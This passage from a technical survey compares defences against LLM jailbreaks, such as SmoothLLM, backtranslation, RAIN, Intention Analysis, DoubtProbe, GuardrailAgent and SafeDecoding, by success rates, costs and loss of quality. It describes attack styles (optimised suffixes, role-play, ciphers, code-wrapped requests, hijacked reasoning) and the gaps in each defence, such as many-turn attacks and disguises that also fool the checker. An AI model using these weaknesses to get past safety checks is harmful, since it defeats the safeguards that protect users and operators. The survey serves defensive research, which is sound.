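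Measurements of model activations also suggest that suffixes and stories have related effects. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (Lin, He et al., 2024) placed prompts on a line through the model's activations running from typical harmful requests to typical harmless ones. In Llama-2-7B, successful GCG suffixes moved a harmful request about halfway to the harmless end, and successful PAIR prompts moved it about two-thirds of the way. A story should keep much of that effect after paraphrasing, since it still reads as a story.

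### SmoothLLM: a vote over damaged copies

SmoothLLM doesn't need a paraphraser. It relies on the fact that a request remains readable with a few typing errors, while an optimised suffix usually stops working. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make several copies of the prompt, for example ten, and change a random share of the characters in each. The changes can fall anywhere, because the system doesn't know whether the prompt has a suffix.
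2. Have the target model answer every copy.
3. Sort the answers into refusals and compliant answers. In the GCG tests, a program did this by searching for stock refusal phrases.
4. If more than half of the answers comply, return one of those at random. Otherwise return one of the refusals.

Let $r$ be the chance that the target model refuses one altered copy of an attack. With ten copies, the whole system refuses if the target model refuses at least five of them. If the copies are independent, the chance of that is

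$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{4} \binom{10}{j}\, r^{j} (1-r)^{10-j}.$$

With $r = 0.8$, this comes to 99.4%, so the vote is much safer than a single altered copy. With $r = 0.2$, it comes to 3.3%, which is much worse. Voting makes the most common result among the copies even more likely, so it helps the attacker if most copies of an attack still work.

To turn the formula into a guarantee, Robey and colleagues had to calculate $r$, so they assumed that attack suffixes are *$k$-unstable*, meaning that a suffix fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters change. The average attack on Llama 2 in their data had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If $k$ is 5, the attack fails on nearly every copy, and the vote will almost certainly result in a refusal. Changing only 2% alters three characters, too few to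 break the suffix.

This guarantee is much weaker than the certificate for erase-and-check, which holds for every suffix up to a set length, because it depends on $k$, a property of the attack that the operator has to guess. Robey and colleagues inferred from experiments that GCG's suffixes are fragile, but an attacker could search for sturdier ones. The assumption of fragility also makes little sense for role-play prompts, since a story can still be understood when it contains typing errors.

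#### Results and cost

The results differ by attack style, as the assumption would suggest. With ten copies and 5% of characters changed, GCG's average success on Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell from 24% to under 1%. PAIR's fell from 53% to 21%, and on Vicuna alone it was still 47%. For the paper's headline chart, Robey and colleagues tried many settings and plotted the best result for each model. The figures given here are more useful because an operator has to choose the settings before seeing the attacks.

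The keyword judge also miscounted some replies. When the edits badly damaged a prompt, the target model often replied that the question contained unrelated words and symbols, and the judge counted this as a successful jailbreak. With few copies, heavier damage could therefore appear to make the defence worse.

Two copies with 10% of characters swapped were enough to cut GCG's success from 98% to 14% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3% on Llama 2. Adding copies increased the delay much less than the computation. On one data-centre processor, Vicuna took about 3.6 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten, presumably because the processor handled the copies as a batch.

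Robey and colleagues argue that most of the computational burden falls on the attacker, since GCG needs about 256,000 queries and 90 minutes or more to produce one suffix. This comparison makes the defence look better than it is, because an attacker can reuse a suffix after generating it once, while the operator must generate nine extra answers to every request, and nearly all requests aren't attacks.

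Those people also get worse answers. With ten copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, fell from 77% to between 62% and 67%, depending on the type of edit. On the science questions of OpenBookQA, it fell from 34% to between 23% and 27%. Llama 2 therefore lost between a fifth and a third of its correct answers on OpenBookQA, although Robey and colleagues describe the defended and undefended scores there as particularly close. They also tried a variant that can return the answer to the unaltered prompt. It matched the undefended models on a test of following instructions and gave similar protection against GCG and PAIR.

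### SemanticSmooth: a vote over rewrites

In SemanticSmooth, Ji and colleagues kept the vote but replaced the random changes to the prompt with rewrites intended to preserve its meaning. The method uses seven types of rewrite: correcting spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing, and reformatting. The target model can do the rewriting itself.

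Each kind of rewrite suits different prompts. Correcting the spelling changes much of a gibberish suffix but almost nothing in a fluent attack, while a summary may remove the fictional frame that makes a fluent attack work. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose the rewrites for each prompt, using GCG attacks, PAIR attacks and harmless instructions as training data.

The next table shows their results on Vicuna-13B for attacks found on the undefended model. AutoDAN evolves handwritten role-play templates. The three attack columns give success rates. The last two columns measure quality by the share of instructions with checkable requirements that the model followed and by its win rate on AlpacaEval. All figures are percentages.

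| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Instructions followed | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 46.8 | 86.9 |
| One paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 20 | 36 | 50 | 29.8 | 72.2 |
| SmoothLLM with character swaps | 0 | 46 | 56 | 18.7 | 58.7 |
| Vote over ten paraphrases | 12 | 40 | 52 | 40.7 | 76.0 |
| Vote over ten summaries | 4 | 28 | 28 | 29.1 | 63.1 |
| SemanticSmooth with learned choice | 2 | 20 | 26 | 44.2 | 84.4 |
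| Erase-and-check | 0 | 10 | 2 | 22.9 | 62.8 |

A vote over ten paraphrases protected Vicuna about as well as one paraphrase by GPT-3.5, but took many times the computation. Summaries stopped more of the fluent attacks than any other single kind of rewrite. Using a network to choose rewrites for each prompt added little protection beyond summaries, but it avoided most of the damage to harmless prompts because the network mostly chose light edits for them.

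AutoDAN is the only attack style in this test that the network had not seen in training, which used GCG and PAIR. Against the full defence, AutoDAN succeeded 26% of the time on Vicuna and never on Llama 2 or GPT-3.5. AlpacaEval is a better guide to quality on new material than the instruction-following test, because the harmless training prompts came from the same collection as that test. The defence lowered AlpacaEval scores by 2.5 points on Vicuna, 2.4 on GPT-3.5 and 8.5 on Llama 2. It also reduced the share of instructions that Llama 2 followed from 45% to 31%.

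Even a small rewrite can distort a harmless request. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, the user asks for a film review in English, all in lower case. Summarising the request drops the English requirement, and rewriting it in the past tense turns the command into a statement that somebody wrote a review.

The erase-and-check row also shows that the defence's original tests, which used easy prompts, gave too favourable an impression. With Vicuna as the filter, erase-and-check stopped more of the fluent attacks than any rewriting method, but the model followed only half as many ordinary instructions. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop to false positives.

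SemanticSmooth makes ten calls to rewrite the prompt and ten to answer the rewrites, before the answers are judged. Under the cost model used earlier, that is an overhead of more than 900%.

### Backtranslation: guessing the request from the answer

The attacker writes the prompt but has only indirect control over the answer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, use this to recover a request without its disguise:

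1. The target model answers the user's original prompt. If it refuses, the system returns a stock refusal and stops.
2. A second model reads only the answer and guesses what the user asked for. If several requests would fit, it gives the most harmful one.
3. The target model responds to the guessed request. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt as well. Otherwise the user receives the first answer unchanged.

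In one example, PAIR had wrapped a request about theft in a story. GPT-3.5 complied with the paraphrased prompt, which kept the story, but refused the backtranslated one, which kept only the request about theft.

The following table gives results for Vicuna-13B on 50 harmful requests, with success rates in per cent. The GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN columns again use attacks found on the undefended model. In the "PAIR on the defended system" column, PAIR could query the target model and the defence together. MT-Bench rates the quality of answers to 80 harmless prompts on a scale of 1 to 10, and the last column gives the average time per MT-Bench prompt.

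| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | PAIR on the defended system | MT-Bench | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 92 | 96 | 92 | 6.80 | 41.6 |
| Paraphrase | 16 | 20 | 70 | 96 | 6.69 | 45.4 |
| SmoothLLM | 8 | 24 | 76 | 98 | 5.89 | 128.1 |
| Backtranslation | 2 | 6 | 4 | 44 | 6.34 | 86.9 |

Backtranslation is the only method in the table that did about as well against fixed fluent attacks as against suffixes. It uses two calls to the target model and one to the guessing model, which roughly doubled the time per prompt. The second response is only used to check for a refusal, so the system can cut it off early. Stopping it after 20 tokens reduced the average time to 49.9 seconds, about 20% more than with no defence, and GCG's success rate rose only from 2% to 4%. The choice of guessing model made little difference.

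The loss of quality comes from bad guesses. If the second model guesses that a harmless answer came from a harmful request, the user gets a refusal. To prevent this, the system calculates how likely the target model was to give the first answer to the guessed request, and ignores the guess if that likelihood is too low. Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell to 6.11 without this check, compared with 6.34 with it.

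The check may not help users with innocent questions about dangerous subjects. An answer about which cleaning products not to mix could also be a reply to a request for dangerous combinations, and the guessing model is instructed to prefer the more harmful reading. MT-Bench can't show how often this would happen, because it wasn't designed to test borderline questions.

The measured loss of quality from paraphrasing also depends on the test. Paraphrasing lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench score by less than 2%, but in Ji and colleagues' tests, the share of instructions that Vicuna followed fell by more than a third. The results probably differ because a paraphrase usually keeps the topic of a question but often loses an exact requirement about length, format or wording.

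### Suffixes, stories and the target model

As expected, paraphrasing stopped at least 80% of suffix attacks in both sets of results on Vicuna, but only 30% to 50% of AutoDAN's role-play prompts. The gap almost disappears on Llama 2, which had more safety training. Wang, Bai and colleagues found that 60% of AutoDAN attacks on Llama-2-13B worked without a defence and none worked with paraphrasing. A paraphrase that keeps the role-play story may still weaken it enough for a model with more safety training to refuse, so results on Vicuna alone would understate how well paraphrasing works against fluent attacks.

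Persuasive appeals were harder to stop. Against GPT-3.5, 92% of a published set of persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP) worked with no defence, 80% with SmoothLLM, 62% with paraphrasing and 30% with backtranslation. Rewriting can even help an attacker. On Vicuna, one handwritten jailbreak template that circulates online succeeded more often after paraphrasing or SmoothLLM's edits than with no defence.

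The exact rates vary widely between laboratories. For PAIR prompts against SmoothLLM on Vicuna-13B, Robey and colleagues reported 47% attack success, Ji and colleagues 46%, and Wang, Bai and colleagues 24%. One reason is how each test judges success. In Wang, Bai and colleagues' test, GPT-4 rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10 and only a 10 counted as a successful attack, so a detailed harmful answer rated 9 counted as a success for the defence.

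The four papers concentrate on suffixes, fluent rewrites and templates, and give little evidence about encodings, many-turn conversations or split tasks. A capable paraphraser might decode an encoded request so that the target model could refuse it, while a weaker one might copy it unchanged. Wang, Bai and colleagues name ciphers as a likely weakness of backtranslation, because the guessing model may be unable to read an encoded answer.

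### Attacks found before the defence was added

Most of these success rates come from attacks that researchers optimised on an undefended model and then passed through the defence, so the attacker never learns that the prompt is being rewritten. Wang, Bai and colleagues had little choice but to test GCG and AutoDAN this way, because both methods use the target model's token probabilities and it isn't clear what those would be for a system with several stages.

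PAIR needs only the system's replies, so it can attack a defended system directly. When it did so on Vicuna, its success rate rose from 20% in the fixed test to 96% against paraphrasing, and from 6% to 44% against backtranslation. Part of the increase comes from the number of tries. In the fixed test, the defence had to stop one prompt that PAIR had already chosen, whereas in the direct attack it had to stop every one of up to 60 prompts for each harmful request.

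Ji and colleagues also ran PAIR on defended systems. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against paraphrasing on Vicuna and 34% of the time against SemanticSmooth. It succeeded 48% of the time against SmoothLLM, about half the 98% that Wang, Bai and colleagues reported. Differences between the judges don't easily explain this gap, because the test with the higher rate used the stricter definition of a successful attack.

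Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against an adapted version of GCG. The defence has no usable gradient, so they optimised suffixes against a stand-in that alters tokens instead of characters, then tried them on the real system. The new suffixes worked no better than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence of robustness, because text optimisers in 2023 often failed even where success was possible. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested attacks on cases where a working adversarial input was guaranteed to exist, and the best methods still failed to find it.

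## Experiments on checking a request or an answer in several steps

Paraphrasing tends to preserve the story in a role-play prompt. Multi-step evaluation instead uses its extra model calls to judge the request or the answer, so it should cope better with fluent attacks if the checker can recognise disguised harmful content. The tests from 2023 and 2024 used models that are now obsolete, but tests of three systems from 2026 add some larger target models and newer attacks.

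### Judging the finished answer

LLM Self Defense, the simplest design, adds one call in which a language model checks the finished answer. The checker can be another copy of the target model. It isn't given the user's prompt, so a story or suffix in that prompt can affect it only through the answer.

In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, and had each model judge both sets. GPT-3.5 caught 98% of its own harmful answers and all of Llama 2's, with no false positives. Llama 2 also caught at least 98% of the harmful answers, but wrongly flagged 9% of its own harmless answers and 38% of GPT-3.5's. When the question about whether the answer was harmful came before the answer instead of after it, Llama 2's false positive rates rose to 42% and 80%, respectively, and it flagged an answer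 about opening a spreadsheet.

Phute and colleagues claim that their method cuts attack success to "virtually 0", but their experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. They picked openly harmful Llama 2 answers by hand, so they never tested the checker on encoded or disguised ones. They obtained the harmful answers by using fictional framing and forcing the model's opening words, and failed to reproduce the optimised-suffix attack. The sample was also small, and finding no false positives in 100 harmless answers is compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 3%, or nearly 30,000 wrongly blocked answers per million harmless ones.

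*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (2024) found that ordinary language models could still recognise harmful inputs and outputs with adversarial suffixes attached, where Llama Guard and commercial moderation services failed. It also found attacks that work on the self-checking model, but that model still did better under attack than the alternatives.

### Evaluating and rewinding

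RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference) checks the answer while the model is writing it, and backs up when the text turns harmful:

1. From the text written so far, the model proposes several short continuations.
2. A search picks one of them to explore and extends it.
3. The model judges whether the resulting text is harmful, which scores −1, or harmless, which scores +1. It judges twice with the two options swapped, in case it favours whichever comes first, and the search uses the average.
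4. The search updates the scores along the path it took, rewinds to the starting point and tries again.
5. When the most-visited continuation scores high enough, or the search reaches its limit, the model commits to that continuation and moves on.

In step 2, the search picks the continuation $Y$ with the highest value of

$$v(Y) + c\,p(Y)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(Y)}.$$

Here $v$ is the average score so far, $p$ is the probability the model gives to the continuation, $n$ is the number of visits to it, $N$ is the total number of visits to all candidates, and $c$ is a constant set to 2. The second term steers the search towards likely continuations that it has rarely visited.

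*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) raised the share of harmless answers that LLaMA 30B gave to sensitive questions from 82% to 97%. Having the model write 500 answers and choose the best raised it to only 88%.

RAIN reduced jailbreaks much more on the larger model tested. It lowered the success rate of GCG suffixes, optimised on each undefended model, from 86% to 72% on Vicuna 7B and from 94% to 19% on Vicuna 33B. A likely reason is that small models are bad at evaluating their own text. LLaMA 7B classified its own text correctly 52% of the time, close to chance, compared with 98% for Llama 2 70B. Li and colleagues tested no jailbreak other than GCG and make no claim about attacks adapted to RAIN.

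RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation on three models with 30 to 70 billion parameters, but only 24% longer on Qwen2.5-72B in Yin and colleagues' 2026 tests of DoubtProbe. The newer model's safety training may explain much of the difference, because RAIN's search can stop early when the first continuations are already harmless. Li and colleagues also found that the overhead shrank on safer models. An operator therefore can't assume that either figure will hold for another model.

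### Stating the intention before answering

Intention Analysis calls the target model twice. In the first call, the model is asked to state the essential intention of the user's message, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. The second call includes that exchange and an instruction to answer the message without any unsafe content.

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared Intention Analysis with two methods that need less work. *Input Check* applies a question like the one in LLM Self Defense to the request instead of the answer. *Self-Reminder* adds a safety reminder to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent, over five sets of attacks for the two open models and four for GPT-3.5. The last two columns compare the undefended model with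 Intention Analysis.

| Target model | No defence | Input Check | Self-Reminder | Intention Analysis | Seconds per request | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0 | 48.6 | 48.0 | 2.9 | 10.2 → 17.3 | 66.2 → 63.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.8 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 7.4 → 10.6 | 78.8 → 69.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6.1 → 8.3 | 80.3 → 76.6 |

The Vicuna row is good evidence that stating the user's intention helps. AutoDAN's role-play prompts succeeded every time against Input Check and 98.5% of the time against the reminder, but only 10.5% of the time against Intention Analysis. Vicuna could evidently describe the user's intention even when it couldn't give a correct yes-or-no verdict.

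On Llama 3, however, the one-line reminder worked almost as well and added no measurable delay. The multi-step method lowered Llama 3's AlpacaEval score by nine points and DeepSeek 67B's by almost eight, although Zhang and colleagues say it avoids the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Responses took 18% to 70% longer across the eight models tested. The success rates, except those for DAN prompts, are based on a check for stock refusal phrases.

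### A second model checking in parallel

SelfDefend runs a second model, called a shadow model, alongside the target model. The "direct" version checks the request for harmful content, and the "intent" version first identifies what the user is trying to achieve.

DoubtProbe also runs in parallel. It uses three calls to compare the request with a version rebuilt from an outline, and a fourth to audit the original wording. The system blocks the request if it fails either check.

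Yin and colleagues tested both defences, along with RAIN, on Qwen2.5-72B. In the table, *random search* finds a suffix by trial and error, and *CodeAttack* hides a request in pieces of code. The first four columns show attack success rates for fixed prompts, and all figures are percentages.

| Defence | DAN role-play | Random search | PAIR | CodeAttack | False positives | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
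| None | 42.8 | 83.0 | 45.1 | 15.2 | 0.1 | – |
| SelfDefend, direct | 39.2 | 47.0 | 19.5 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| SelfDefend, intent | 37.4 | 4.0 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| RAIN | 39.7 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 24.0 |
| DoubtProbe | 24.9 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 5.0 |

No method stopped even half of the DAN prompts that worked on the undefended model. These prompts read as coherent prose, so an outline can preserve their content and DoubtProbe's comparison finds nothing missing. With the comparison alone, 42.3% of DAN prompts succeeded, almost the same as with no defence. Against CodeAttack, the comparison alone cut the success rate to 0.4%, while the audit alone left it at 8.7%. Against PAIR, the audit alone matched the full system, while the comparison alone let through 34% of attacks. The two checks therefore miss different attacks, and extra checks are worth their false positives only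 when that is the case.

The 5% delay understates DoubtProbe's compute overhead, because all four calls ran on the same 72-billion-parameter model as the target and two of them generate a version of the request. The timings also come from only ten prompts sent one at a time, so they don't measure the delay when the checks compete with other users' requests for the same processors.

The comparison with rival defences also needs caution. In this test, SmoothLLM refused 96% of harmless prompts and Llama Guard 3 refused 81%, rates that would make either unusable. *Capability-Routed Guard* (Liu, Wu and Sakuma, 2026) found that Llama Guard 3 raised refusals on ordinary questions only from 1.3% to 2.5%. The test's set-up probably put some of the rivals at a disadvantage, and this may also have affected the SelfDefend and RAIN figures, which come from the same test.

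Yin and colleagues also let three attack programs query the defended system and improve their prompts. PAIR's success rate rose from 4.9% to 10%, and a version of AutoDAN reached 22%.

### Several agents with separate roles

AutoDefense, published in 2024, splits the judgement of a finished answer among several copies of a language model. In the three-agent version, one agent works out the intention behind the answer, another infers what prompts could have led to the answer, and a third gives the verdict. The second agent's task resembles backtranslation, except that the target model never responds to the inferred prompts.

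Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) independently tested AutoDefense in *GuardrailAgent*, using only prompts that had already drawn harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model with weak safety training. AutoDefense detected 47.3% of these attacks and took 8.0 seconds per request. This test is harder than most because it leaves out every attack that the target model refuses by itself.

GuardrailAgent, Chang and colleagues' own system, detected 88.5% of the same attacks. Its two agents can each make several model calls. The input agent compares the prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks and, if none is similar enough, with summaries of 30 research papers on attack methods. The output agent compares the answer with about 900 answers that earlier jailbreaks produced. When the output agent catches something the input agent missed, the system adds the prompt to its collection.

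| Agent | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input agent | 8,500 | 1,600 | 6.8 |
| Output agent | 5,300 | 360 | 3.6 |

With GPT-4.1-mini, a request that the input agent blocks costs about $0.006 on average, and one that passes through both agents costs about $0.009. Harmless requests normally pass through both, so a million of them would cost about $9,000, and users would wait an average of about ten seconds longer for each response. Most of that time is the round trip to an outside provider, which an operator could reduce by hosting its own model.

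On these figures, the output agent hardly seems worth adding. The input agent missed 13.7% of the attacks, and the output agent caught 15.9% of those, which raises overall detection by only about two percentage points.

Across a broader set of more than 1,400 attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9%, against 72.0% for Llama Guard 4. However, most of the attack styles were not held out, since the collection already contained GCG and PAIR prompts and the 30 papers included those that introduced AutoDAN and TAP. When Chang and colleagues emptied the collection, the input agent detected 3.3% of attacks at first and about 80% after the system had processed roughly 90 of them. The system can therefore learn a repeated template quickly, but only after someone has used it in an attack. PAIR and TAP were the hardest to learn because their prompts vary more. Even with the full collection,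 detection on ChatGLM3-6B was 76% for PAIR and 78% for TAP, compared with 100% for AutoDAN.

Matching against old jailbreaks also produces false positives. GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts written by ChatGPT. One flagged prompt asked for a debugging exercise for interns, and another asked for a day's itinerary in Rome. Both assigned the model a role, as many old jailbreaks do.

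### Limiting what the target model may reason about

*Large reasoning models* write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and recent attacks interfere with those steps. Capability-Routed Guard is a defence against such attacks for operators who can use a model only through its provider's interface. It works as follows:

1. A smaller helper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main tests, separates the task the user is asking for from the surrounding story, instructions and supplied reasoning.
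2. The helper gives the request a risk score from 0 to 5.
3. The system blocks high-risk requests. It sends the others to the target model, usually in a cleaned-up version, and restricts the target's reasoning if the request is doubtful. For Gemini, the limit is 1,024 tokens.
4. A further check compares the answer with the task from step 1.
5. If the target model refuses a request that the helper had judged harmless, a fallback model answers it briefly.

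Liu and colleagues tested the system with five attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. CoT-Hijacking surrounds the request with harmless reasoning, Mousetrap leads the model through a series of transformations, SEAL stacks several ciphers, AutoRAN searches automatically for a reasoning wrapper, and FicDetail uses detailed fiction. The table shows success rates as percentages. Answer-Then-Check drafts an answer and checks it before releasing it, and IntentionReasoner infers the user's intent and rewrites risky requests.

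| Defence | CoT-Hijacking | Mousetrap | SEAL | AutoRAN | FicDetail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 78 | 100 | 57 | 97 |
| Answer-Then-Check | 95 | 15 | 83 | 16 | 9 |
| IntentionReasoner | 55 | 57 | 94 | 12 | 3 |
| Capability-Routed Guard | 12 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 11.4% to 12.0% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.8% to 8.8% on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Removing the check on the answer let CoT-Hijacking succeed 26% of the time, and removing the fallback nearly doubled the refusals. Liu and colleagues also gave a CoT-Hijacking attacker full knowledge of the defence's instructions. More prompts got past the first stage, but the check on the answer caught enough of them to keep the final success rate the same. This test covered only one adapted version of one attack.

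#### Which requests the timing includes

Liu and colleagues point out that the total time of an attack run is a misleading measure of a defence's speed. The attack program stops as soon as it succeeds, so a weak defence can appear fast. They therefore time only the requests on which the defence worked. By that measure, their system was about as fast as IntentionReasoner and much faster than Answer-Then-Check.

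Checking a request in several steps can save time on attacks but adds time to harmless requests. Suppose each helper call takes 2 seconds and the target model takes 20. An attack that the system blocks after two helper calls takes 4 seconds, because the target model never runs. A harmless question takes 26 seconds, which covers two helper calls, the target model's answer and a final check. Timing only successful defences would leave out this longer delay, although nearly all real traffic is harmless. To estimate what users will experience, a tester has to time harmless requests separately.

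### When the disguise also fools the checker

Every method described here depends on a model recognising what the attacker has tried to hide, so a disguise that works on the target model may also work on the checker. Stacked ciphers defeated IntentionReasoner 94% of the time, although its main purpose is to work out the user's intent. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the intent version of SelfDefend let through 60% of requests that CodeAttack had arranged as a series of operations on a Python stack, compared with 97% for the undefended model.

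The attack may also contain instructions that the checker follows. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reactivating Alignment* that this makes defences based on safety prompts vulnerable, since an attacker can tell the model to ignore such prompts or adopt a different persona. Their own defence, SENTINEL, relies on the model's activations instead of asking it for a judgement. While the target model writes, SENTINEL finds the parts of the prompt closest in meaning to the answer so far, on the theory that these contain the real request and not the text disguising it. It then measures whether the model's activations for those parts resemble its activations for requests it would refuse. Chen and colleagues report attack success rates below 5% on Mistral-7B, a model with weak safety training. SENTINEL's threshold should flag about 2.5% of ordinary prompts, and only an operator with access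 to the model's activations can use the method.

There is little evidence for choosing a checker unrelated to the target model, even though the two might share fewer mistakes. When Liu and colleagues changed the helper model that protects Gemini 2.5 Pro, CoT-Hijacking succeeded 14% of the time with OpenAI's o4-mini as the helper, 12% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. At least against this attack, then, a capable checker did slightly better than an unrelated one. The helper also had an advantage over the target because it was instructed to analyse the prompt rather than carry it out. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as its own helper, refusals on XSTest fell from 11.4% without the defence to 3.2%, because the fallback answered harmless questions that the target had refused.

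### Whether more reasoning helps

If checkers fail because they misinterpret the request, extra reasoning should help. Results from the two versions of SelfDefend are consistent with this. Identifying the user's intent first reduced the success rate of random-search attacks from 47% to 4%, while the added delay rose from 1.6% to 6.7%. It made little difference to the success of DAN prompts and none to the overall CodeAttack success rate.

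OpenAI tested the idea on the target model itself in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using its reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. Letting the models reason for longer, without training them against the attacks, lowered the success rate of many attacks, often to near zero. But extra reasoning helped less where the safety policy was ambiguous, because an attacker could look for a wording that the policy seemed to allow. Some attacks also worked by getting the model to reason less.

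The attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro are a further exception, since CoT-Hijacking and SEAL succeeded every time against a model that reasons at length. Capability-Routed Guard therefore reduces the target model's reasoning on doubtful requests, the opposite of OpenAI's approach. The two findings are compatible if the effect of reasoning depends on what the model reasons about. A model that thinks longer about whether to answer can detect a disguised request, but it may only carry out the attack if its extra reasoning follows steps the attacker has set. This favours using the extra computation for a separate check that treats the prompt as evidence to assess, as some safety classifiers that write out their reasoning do.

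### Attack styles missing from the tests

The tests cover different attacks, so a low success rate in one says little about the attacks in another.

| Defence | Attack styles tested | No separate result for |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Self Defense | Forced openings, fictional framing | Suffixes, encodings, many-turn conversations |
| RAIN, original test | Suffixes | All other styles |
| Intention Analysis | Role-play, suffixes, and on GPT-3.5 also ciphers and other languages | PAIR-style rewrites, many-turn conversations |
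| GuardrailAgent | Role-play, suffixes, fluent rewrites, Base64 encoding | Rare languages, split tasks, many-turn conversations |
| DoubtProbe and SelfDefend | Role-play, suffixes, fluent rewrites, ciphers, code | Rare languages, many-turn conversations |
| Capability-Routed Guard | Manipulated reasoning, stacked ciphers, fiction | Suffixes, DAN-style role-play, gradual many-turn attacks |

The most serious gap in these checks is conversations with many turns. Intention Analysis examines the intention behind the user's message, and DoubtProbe checks whether an outline preserves a single request, so each message of a gradual attack could pass both. A checker could read the whole conversation every time, but it would have to process more tokens with each turn. If each message and its answer together added 500 tokens, checking the whole conversation after each of 20 turns would process 105,000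 tokens, compared with 10,000 for checking only the latest exchange.

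## Experiments on separate models trained for safety

Most of the checkers described so far are general-purpose models prompted to look for harm. A safety expert model is trained to detect it, so it needs no elaborate prompt and can be much smaller than the target model. But it may recognise only the kinds of harm and disguise in its training examples. Tests on disguised prompts partly support this, though some of the worst failures have a different cause.

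### Steering the first words of an answer

SafeDecoding uses an expert model to change what the target model writes. To build the expert, Xu and colleagues gave the target model 36 harmful requests, kept up to 72 of its refusals, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them in less than a minute. They avoided public safety datasets because training on them often changes a model's choice of opening words, and the method needs two models that still favour many of the same words.

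At each step, the system lists the tokens that both models consider likely, and lengthens the list until it holds at least five. It then scores each token $x$ on the list:

$$P(x) = p_{\text{target}}(x) + \alpha\,\bigl(p_{\text{expert}}(x) - p_{\text{target}}(x)\bigr).$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the target model's own probabilities, and setting it to 1 gives the expert's. Xu and colleagues used 3, which shifts each of the target model's probabilities by three times its difference from the expert's. Suppose a jailbreak has made the target model 90% likely to open with "Sure" and 5% likely to open with "Sorry", while the expert's figures are 60% and 35%. Before the system rescales the scores to sum to 1, "Sure" gets $0.90 - 3 \times 0.30 = 0$ and "Sorry" gets $0.05 + 3 \times 0.30 = 0.95$. The answer therefore starts with a refusal, even though the expert alone would probably have complied.

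The system steers only the first two tokens of the answer. The research behind GCG had shown that a model that begins by agreeing usually goes on to give the harmful answer, so Xu and colleagues reasoned that steering the opening should be enough to prevent one. Steering the whole answer would take more computation and make the model too cautious with harmless requests.

They also tried the same expert model in two simpler roles, answering users directly and labelling prompts as harmful or not. The table shows attack success rates on Vicuna-7B as percentages, and MT-Bench scores for answer quality. DeepInception is an attack that uses a ready-made fictional scenario as its prompt.

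| Use of the expert | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 88 | 88 | 100 | 6.70 |
| Expert answers alone | 8 | 8 | 18 | 0 | 3.46 |
| Expert labels the prompt | 30 | 70 | 8 | 98 | – |
| SafeDecoding | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6.63 |

The expert refused so many harmless requests that its MT-Bench score was about half the target model's. It refused every DeepInception prompt when it answered directly, but missed nearly all of them when used as a classifier. On Llama 2, using the expert as a classifier stopped no attacks, partly because it often responded to the request instead of classifying it. These results concern a model fine-tuned to refuse, so they don't show how well a model trained to classify would do.

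SafeDecoding amplifies refusals that are already among the target model's possible outputs, and it does badly when there are few of them. On Dolphin, an "uncensored" version of Llama 2, 66% of plain harmful requests still succeeded, compared with 90% without the defence. The DeepInception attack succeeded every time, with or without the defence.

Because SafeDecoding steers only the opening of a response, the model can still refuse at first and then go on to agree. Xu and colleagues call such cases rare, but they made up 31 of 250 responses (12%). The main success rates can miss them because the keyword judge counts any response containing a stock refusal as safe. On Guanaco, for instance, the keyword judge gave DeepInception a success rate of 2% with SafeDecoding, but GPT-4 gave the same responses an average harm score of 2.54 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). Xu and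 colleagues also did not test attacks adapted to the defence. They suggest randomly varying $\alpha$ and the number of steered tokens to make adaptation harder, but leave this to future work.

#### Time per token

The next table gives the average time to generate one token, as a multiple of the time without a defence.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.88 | 0.88 |
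| Self-Reminder | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Example of a refusal added to the prompt | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Retokenisation | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| SafeDecoding | 1.07 | 1.03 |
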